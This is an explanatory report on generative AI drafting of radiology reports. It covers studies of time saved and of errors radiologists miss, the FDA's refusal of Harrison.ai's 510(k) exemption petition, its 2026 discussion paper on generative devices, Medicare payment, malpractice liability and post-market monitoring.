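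A generated impression can also hide a speech recognition error. Suppose a radiologist dictates "no fracture" and the software drops the "no". If the radiologist then dictates an impression of a normal bone, the report contradicts itself, and a careful reader or an automated proofreader may notice. If a language model writes the impression from the faulty text, it will probably report a fracture there too. The report is then consistent, so only someone who looks at the image or remembers the dictation can find the error.

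### Whole drafts generated from images

Other software drafts the entire report from the images before the radiologist dictates anything. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test in routine care, at Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals based in Chicago. The model received the new X-ray, an earlier one for comparison, the reason for the examination and the radiologist's name. In about three seconds it produced a draft that the radiologist could edit in the usual reporting software.

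Over 11,980 X-rays, radiologists averaged 159.8 seconds to complete a report with a draft, compared with 189.2 seconds for their own earlier reports. The 29-second reduction is almost exactly the time MedSpeak added to each report in the 1990s. Radiologists who didn't use the drafts showed no change over the same period, so a general speed-up is an unlikely explanation. But the study wasn't randomised, and radiologists who could choose when to open a draft may have used drafts more for simple cases.

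Radiologists edited the drafts heavily. Their changes amounted to 31 words per 100 in the draft for a typical chest X-ray, and 63 per 100 for other X-rays. Many of these changes may have been stylistic. The researchers did not count how many drafts contained a clinical error.

The researchers measured one kind of error indirectly, by using the drafts to search for unexpected cases of pneumothorax that needed urgent attention. The system flagged 24 of 33 such cases. In the other nine, the draft reported no significant pneumothorax, though radiologists had described eight of these as small, suspected or uncertain. The researchers used the final reports as the reference, so this count leaves out any pneumothorax that both the draft and the radiologist missed.

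The edited reports seemed no worse than ordinary ones. Radiologists later added corrections to 17 of the 11,980 reports made with drafts and 16 of the 11,980 made without them. Reviewers who didn't know which reports had used a draft compared 400 of each and found no significant difference in clinical accuracy. The result is reassuring about common errors, but less so about rare ones. If 2% of ordinary reports contained a serious error, a group of 400 would have eight. Even if drafts doubled that number to 16, the difference could easily be due to chance.

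### Planting errors in the drafts

Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, tested more directly whether radiologists catch a draft's mistakes. They had GPT-4 write simulated drafts from the original reports on 20 chest CT scans, and planted one to three errors in half of the drafts. A radiologist and two trainees completed reports from these drafts and from ordinary templates that described a normal chest.

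The median time fell from 573 to 435 seconds. Reports made from drafts averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors, compared with 0.38 for those made from templates. That is about eight errors in 30 reports and 11 in 29, a difference chance could easily explain. About 15 of the 30 drafts contained planted errors, so if those errors were clinically significant, the readers must have removed many of them.

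The study was too small to show that drafts are safe. The comparison may also have made the drafts look better than they were, because standard text left in a template can cause errors too. The researchers' platform highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether it was right or wrong. This would help readers check a false finding, but the platform could not highlight a finding the draft had left out. Four of the researchers worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI, which develops drafting software.

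Other estimates of time saved are less reliable. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists wrote reports while software suggested text. Their average writing time fell from 114 to 105 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), the developers of a CT model reported a fall from 26 to 13 minutes per scan, but these figures came from a survey of users, and the developers acknowledged that safety needed a separate test.

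On average, AI drafts that no radiologist has edited can come close to human reports. In their review, Huang, Zhu and Ni describe a chest X-ray study in which readers accepted 70.5% of the AI reports and 73.3% of the radiologists' reports. The readers found missed abnormalities in 18.5% of their assessments of AI reports and 17.8% of their assessments of radiologists' reports, and false findings in 11.3% and 9.7%, respectively. The same readers judged many of the reports, so the 8,580 assessments behind each figure are not independent. Of the 101 studies in the review, only five were prospective or took place in real-world practice, and the reviewers considered none of them to have a low risk of bias.

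### What clinics can buy

In June 2026, the FDA gave breakthrough device designation to First Read, Aidoc's software for drafting chest X-ray reports (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). The designation gives a developer closer contact with the FDA and priority in review, but it is not clearance to sell the product. Aidoc already supplies other software to nearly 2,000 hospitals, so First Read could spread quickly if the FDA clears it. In November, Harrison.ai announced the same designation for its own drafting software (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

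In November 2026, a2z Radiology AI announced that its a2z-Drafter was certified under the EU's medical device rules. The software looks for 182 findings on CT scans of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis, and a hospital's reporting system can turn its results into a draft report. The company says the product has no FDA clearance and is not on sale in the United States.

At least one American company, Natoe AI (2026), says it already uses "FDA-cleared" software to draft a report before a radiologist sees the case. The company, which provides remote reading for hospitals, did not identify the software or the clearance in its announcement, so it is unclear what the FDA had reviewed.

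### The proofreading problem again

A radiologist who edits an AI draft is in much the same position as one who edits dictated text. In both cases, the text reads well, nobody else will check it, and the main reason for using the software is to save time. But the radiologist has no memory of dictating the AI draft, which may make a wrong word easier to notice.

Radiologists may also find it harder to notice a wrong conclusion in a drafted report. A radiologist who dictates forms an opinion from the image before any text exists, but one who opens a draft first sees the software's conclusion before forming their own, as with the "normal" tags in the German mammography study. Fluent text could strengthen this influence because it sounds confident, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly.

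Omissions are a particular concern. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, points out that they are hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing. An automated proofreader would not solve this, because a draft that never mentions a lung nodule contains no contradiction to detect. Wang and colleagues excluded such errors from their study because only the image can reveal them.

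*Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025) also provides evidence that users don't simply accept what the software writes. Trainees and medical students completed chest X-ray reports that AI had already filled in. They did better than without AI but worse than the AI alone, so they must have overruled some of its correct answers. The results may not apply to experienced radiologists, and everyone used the AI version last, after reading the same X-rays twice.

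In a small experiment reported in *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026), one radiologist compared 100 AI reports with the X-rays and found clinically significant errors in eight. Two weeks later, the radiologist checked the same reports again, this time with the model's step-by-step reasoning, and found errors in those eight and in three more that the first check had missed. The reasoning may have helped, or the radiologist may have benefited from a second look. The median time per report rose from 24.5 to 42.5 seconds, and those 18 extra seconds would use up about 60% of the time that drafts saved at Northwestern.

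## Approval, payment and liability for newer tools, 2018 to 2026

Medicare stopped paying separately for CAD in 2018. In *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, Elmore and Lee (2022) drew on CAD's history to call for changes in payment, regulatory review, malpractice and the monitoring of products after they go on sale.

AuntMinnie's *What lessons can be learned from mammography CAD?* describes proposals to make payment depend on better outcomes for patients, which in mammography would mean finding more of the dangerous invasive cancers and having fewer interval cancers. Because such evidence takes years to gather, insurers would pay for a new tool on condition that researchers study its effects, and would review the results periodically. The proposals also call for the FDA to keep evaluating products after clearing them, and for national legislation on who is responsible when a radiologist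 using AI misses a cancer.

### An easier route to market

American law sorts medical devices into three classes, described in FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025). Class I devices need to meet only general rules. Class II devices also need special controls, such as performance standards or surveillance after sale. Class III devices need premarket approval, which R2 had to obtain for the ImageChecker. In 2020 the FDA moved detection software of this kind to class II, so its makers now need only 510(k) clearance.

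A 510(k) review compares a new product with one already on sale. Elmore and Lee pointed out that a maker of mammography products could therefore obtain clearance with a small reader study and evidence that its product was no worse than existing technology such as CAD. By then large studies had found no benefit from CAD in ordinary clinics, so a new product could enter the market by matching one that hadn't helped.

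According to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices by this route in 2025, or about one every working day.

In January 2021 the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed to exempt such software from 510(k) review. The government later withdrew the proposal, but a company revived the idea in 2025.

### Harrison.ai's petition

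Harrison.ai sells software for reading chest X-rays and brain CT scans. On 22 October 2025 it asked the FDA for a partial exemption, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review. The petition covered software that detects abnormalities, helps diagnose them, or does both, as well as triage software, which alerts radiologists to urgent scans.

A company that already had a clearance in a related category could have sold further products without another review. In return, it would have had to monitor its products after sale, disclose more about them and train their users. A clearance for triage software would have counted only towards more triage software, but one for any of the other three types would have counted for all three.

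In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company argues that slow regulation harms American patients. Radiologists in Sydney or London can use software that checks for far more findings than any available in Chicago. The company cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 American radiologists by 2033 and estimates that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States. At a rural hospital, a chest X-ray taken at night may go unread until much later, and software could flag a lung cancer that would otherwise be missed.

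This argument is strongest where patients would otherwise wait a long time for any reading. The large studies of CAD did not cover that situation, because radiologists read every mammogram promptly enough with or without it. But Harrison.ai has a commercial interest in the argument, and a delay harms patients only if the delayed products work. The later studies detected no loss to women whose clinics were slow to buy CAD.

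### The objections and the refusal

RSNA (2026) opposed the exemption. It argued that clearance for one product is weak evidence about the next, because a model trained on mammograms may not perform as well on lung nodules. It also warned that failures of radiology AI may go unnoticed. Software that misses a cancer leaves the image unmarked, without the visible defects that a broken scanner produces.

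If an update lowered the share of cancers a program marks from 90% to 80%, and five women in 1,000 had cancer, the program would leave one more cancer unmarked for every 2,000 mammograms. A radiologist who reads 1,000 a year would see such a case about once every two years, and might not notice the cancer even then.

The American College of Radiology (2026), the profession's main American association, listed conditions for granting the petition rather than opposing it outright. It feared that some companies would seek an easy clearance just to gain the exemption for more difficult products. It said a clearance for chest X-rays should not cover chest CT. Its members also worried that clinics would have to check the software themselves without payment.

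By law, the petition would have counted as granted if the FDA had not answered within 180 days. The FDA refused it on 1 April 2026, with less than three weeks left. *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the agency considered the exemption both against the public interest and beyond its legal powers. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reports that the petition had argued the opposite, citing a partial exemption from 2018.

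Carey gives the FDA's main reasons. A past clearance doesn't show that a company is competent to develop a different product, or even that it will follow the same process again. The petition gave the FDA no way to evaluate each company's plan for monitoring its products. The FDA also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software less safe or effective. In screening mammography, a doctor often can't tell a correct flag from a false one without a biopsy.

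The FDA added that, over several years, it had put on hold every submission that it later cleared under one product code. The reasons for each hold included problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the companies had earlier clearances, so the FDA concluded that experienced companies still need review. Harrison.ai took the holds as a sign that the FDA's demands are unreasonable. The number of holds isn't enough to determine who is right, and it would help to know how often a hold led a company to change its software or its claims and how often the company only had to supply more paperwork.

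After the refusal, Harrison.ai backed a proposal to accept tests of the software alone as the main evidence, in place of expensive reader studies. The American College of Radiology had also suggested that reader studies might matter less if only doctors qualified to read the images unaided could use the software. CAD did well alone on test sets but did not help in clinics, which is a strong reason for caution. Reader studies can't show how people will behave after years of use, but they do test doctors using the software.

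The FDA instead recommended predetermined change control plans, which let a company describe updates in advance and then make them without a new submission. Such a plan would suit a product like Vara's, which changed ten times during one study. Harrison.ai replied that these plans don't solve its main problem, the amount of evidence the FDA requires for software that looks for many findings at once.

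### Rules for generative devices

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. The agency said the paper was neither guidance nor a change of policy. A spokesperson told MedTech Dive that by September the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. Natoe AI nevertheless claims to draft reports with "FDA-cleared" software. Unless the FDA has authorised a generative device since September, either the product is not generative or the clearance covers some other function.

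Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA suggests grading each software function on two scales. The first is how independently the software acts, with four levels: offering information, directing a doctor's action, acting under supervision and acting alone. The second is how serious the harm would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The FDA might require more evidence as the software's independence and the possible harm increase.

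Under this scheme, software that drafts a report for a radiologist to edit would probably rank as less risky than software that issues the report itself. This ranking is reasonable, but it relies on the radiologist to catch mistakes, which even very experienced readers often failed to do in Dratsch's experiment. A measure of how often users catch the software's errors would make the first scale more informative.

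For review before sale, the FDA drew on how doctors train and qualify. Software would first be tested on benchmarks, which are standard tests of knowledge and safety. Its maker would then confirm the results in a clinical setting, for example on old patient records or in a prospective study. Another option is "shadow deployment", in which the software runs on current patients without affecting their care, as Google's did in Britain. A shadow test can't show whether radiologists will rely on the software too much, because they don't see its output.

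The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Four months earlier it had rejected Harrison.ai's petition for a similar exchange, but that petition would have removed the review before sale, which the discussion paper would keep. Lenz, who advises companies on device regulation, notes that the FDA has raised this idea before and been reluctant to act on it.

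Generative products raise a further problem because many will run on a model that another company owns and updates. The FDA holds the maker of the finished device responsible for evaluating it, and asked how makers could detect and respond to such updates. It proposed that model developers voluntarily file confidential information with the agency. Covington, in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), expects formal guidance to take months or years. A similar discussion paper on AI devices came out in 2019, and the key guidance followed years later.

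### Who pays for the newer tools

In the early 2000s, Medicare began paying clinics for using CAD, whether or not it helped. Patients themselves pay for some newer mammography software. The imaging company RadNet began offering an AI reading for $60 in 2023 and later cut the price to $40, according to Radiology Business' *Rayus Radiology joins others in offering $40 mammography AI add-on service*. RadNet, which owns the company that makes the software, estimated that about 40% of women chose to pay.

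At that rate, RadNet collects an average of $16 for every woman screened. Medicare paid $16.50 for each use of CAD in 2008, so the income per mammogram is almost the same, but it now comes from patients who opt in.

RSNA's *Women Pay for AI to Boost Mammogram Findings* (2024) describes the study offered as evidence for the service, which covered 747,604 women at ten practices. More than a third enrolled in the AI programme, and those who did were 21% more likely to have a cancer detected. If clinics otherwise find five cancers per 1,000 women and the whole difference is due to AI, 1,000 women would together pay $40,000 for about one more cancer found.

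But the women decided for themselves whether to enrol, and those who know they are at higher risk may be more willing to pay. A higher detection rate is also a weaker result than Elmore and Lee asked for, since the extra cancers detected may include some that would never have caused harm.

RadNet hopes insurers will take over the cost. In Radiology Business' *Women who pay for mammography AI see higher cancer detection rates*, the company's representative Sorensen compares the service with tomosynthesis, which many centres at first offered only to patients who could pay. This put pressure on insurers, and more than 90% now cover it. If the same happens with AI, patient demand may lead insurers to cover it before anyone knows whether the software reduces interval cancers. Meanwhile, women who can't afford $40 would go without, which would be unfair if the software works.

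In July 2026, Medicare proposed to place all "software as a medical service" in its payment groups for new technology during 2027 while it considered a broader strategy, according to National Law Review's *CMS Releases CY 2027 Outpatient Prospective Payment System and Ambulatory Surgical Center* (2026). Medicare sets these groups by what a service costs, so the payment would not depend on patients' outcomes. The final rule followed on 4 November, but National Law Review's *2027 OPPS Final Rule* does not list the software policy among the key developments, so it is unclear whether Medicare adopted it.

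A change to hospital inpatient payment comes closer to what Elmore and Lee wanted. Medicare pays hospitals extra for certain new technologies, and products with the FDA's breakthrough designation have had an easier route to qualify. Holland & Knight's *CMS Releases Fiscal Year 2027 IPPS And LTCH Final Rule* reports that 16 of the 19 technologies newly approved for 2027 qualified this way. Medicare will close the easier route to applications for fiscal year 2028 onwards, so makers of breakthrough products will have to show a substantial clinical improvement, as other applicants already do. They will have to show it only once, whereas Elmore and Lee wanted insurers to keep reviewing the results.

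### Liability and the order of reading

Elmore and Lee warned that AI could draw more parties into malpractice suits over missed cancers and leave it unclear which of them was responsible. Radiologists also have to consider how a jury would see their use of the software.

In a 2026 experiment, 282 mock jurors considered a case in which a radiologist missed an abnormality that AI had flagged. Nearly 75% faulted a radiologist who read the scan only once, after the flag appeared, compared with 53% for one who read it both before and after seeing the flag. Assuming that half the jurors considered each version, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points.

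The jurors' preference matches the reading order the FDA required for CAD. Elmore and Lee thought automation bias was likely to do harm if doctors saw the software's output before making their own assessment. A clinic therefore has both a legal and a medical reason to have its radiologists read first. Doing so takes more time, which is a particular drawback if the clinic bought the software to read faster.

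Even after two readings, more than half of the jurors blamed the radiologist, which supports Donald Berry's point that an ignored flag could count against a radiologist in court. A radiologist worried about this may agree with a flag to be safe. Agreeing with a wrong flag gives the patient an unnecessary test but is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, whereas rejecting a correct one leaves a record of the mistake.

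If radiologists in the German study PRAIM had accepted every alert to protect themselves, they would have selected about four more women per 1,000 for further assessment. With older CAD, accepting every prompt would have meant recalling most of the women. Rarer alerts deserve more attention, but they also make it practical for radiologists to accept all of them defensively.

Mock jurors may not decide as a real jury would after hearing expert witnesses and deliberating. The two figures also apply only to cases where the software's flag was correct. They don't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed the software and was wrong, or who missed a cancer on an image the software had cleared. That last case will matter more as programmes rely on software to tag most mammograms as normal.

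### Who watches the software after sale

The FDA's main source of reports on faulty devices is a database called MAUDE, which depends on somebody noticing a problem and reporting it. The American College of Radiology considers it inadequate for radiology AI because radiologists who disagree with the software rarely stop work to file a complaint. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that a product is safe.

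Hospitals can check products themselves, and RSNA reports that many practices have found AI does not perform as expected on their own patients. It also warns that small changes in the software, the images or a clinic's workflow can alter the results. Large institutions may be able to afford repeated tests, but the American College of Radiology says that most practices lack the resources and have to trust the manufacturer. Insurers paid clinics extra for using CAD, but no insurer pays specifically for checking whether the newer software works.

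Manufacturers have duties too, but Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that they do not always keep their products working well. They may also be unable to see what happens when a clinic uses several companies' products together. RSNA wants manufacturers and users to report problems directly to the FDA. It also wants every product to have a change control plan, which is currently voluntary.

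The American College of Radiology runs a registry, Assess-AI, which compares how a product performs at different sites. In its comments on the petition, the college asked the FDA to make participation a condition of any exemption. The FDA refused the exemption, so the condition never took effect.

A registry of this kind could show that a program flags twice as many scans at one hospital as at another. It would also need records of later diagnoses to count cancers that both the software and the radiologist missed. Fenton's and Lehman's studies had such records for CAD, but their results came years after most clinics had bought the software. Elmore and Lee wanted newer products studied the same way in large screening populations.

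Better monitoring may also add to radiologists' worries about liability. Under the petition, users would have been able to export the software's results. Researchers need these records to measure how often radiologists wrongly reject a flag, but a patient's lawyer could use the same records in court.

### Why dictation software is treated differently

None of the device types in Harrison.ai's petition includes speech-to-text software, probably because American law defines a medical device largely by what its maker intends it to do. CAD analyses an image to help find disease, while dictation software records what a doctor has already concluded, so it looks more like office equipment. The radiologist also takes responsibility for the text by signing it.

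This distinction does not depend on how much harm an error could do. A dropped "no" can give the referring doctor a false diagnosis, just as a false alarm from detection software can if the radiologist accepts it. The proposed registries and reporting systems are for software that analyses images, so they would not count errors like those the Mayo Clinic's transcriptionists found.

Language models make the boundary of FDA regulation harder to draw. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools now on sale stay just outside it, for example by helping with administrative work. The FDA has also relaxed its view of software that gives a doctor a single recommendation. Such software can now avoid review if it meets the agency's other criteria. According to a press report quoted by Discoveries in Health Policy (2025), this seems to allow the unregulated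 use of generative AI to summarise a radiologist's findings.

In its August discussion paper, the FDA acknowledged that some generative functions used in healthcare may fall outside its device oversight but did not specify which, as Covington points out. Products that draft a report from the image seem likely to need clearance, since MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has given breakthrough designation to two of them, one from Aidoc and one from a subsidiary of Radiology Partners. A program that writes the conclusion from dictated findings may not need it, even though the program has to select the findings that matter. A hospital that buys such a program may have no independent evidence of its error rate unless it tests the program itself.
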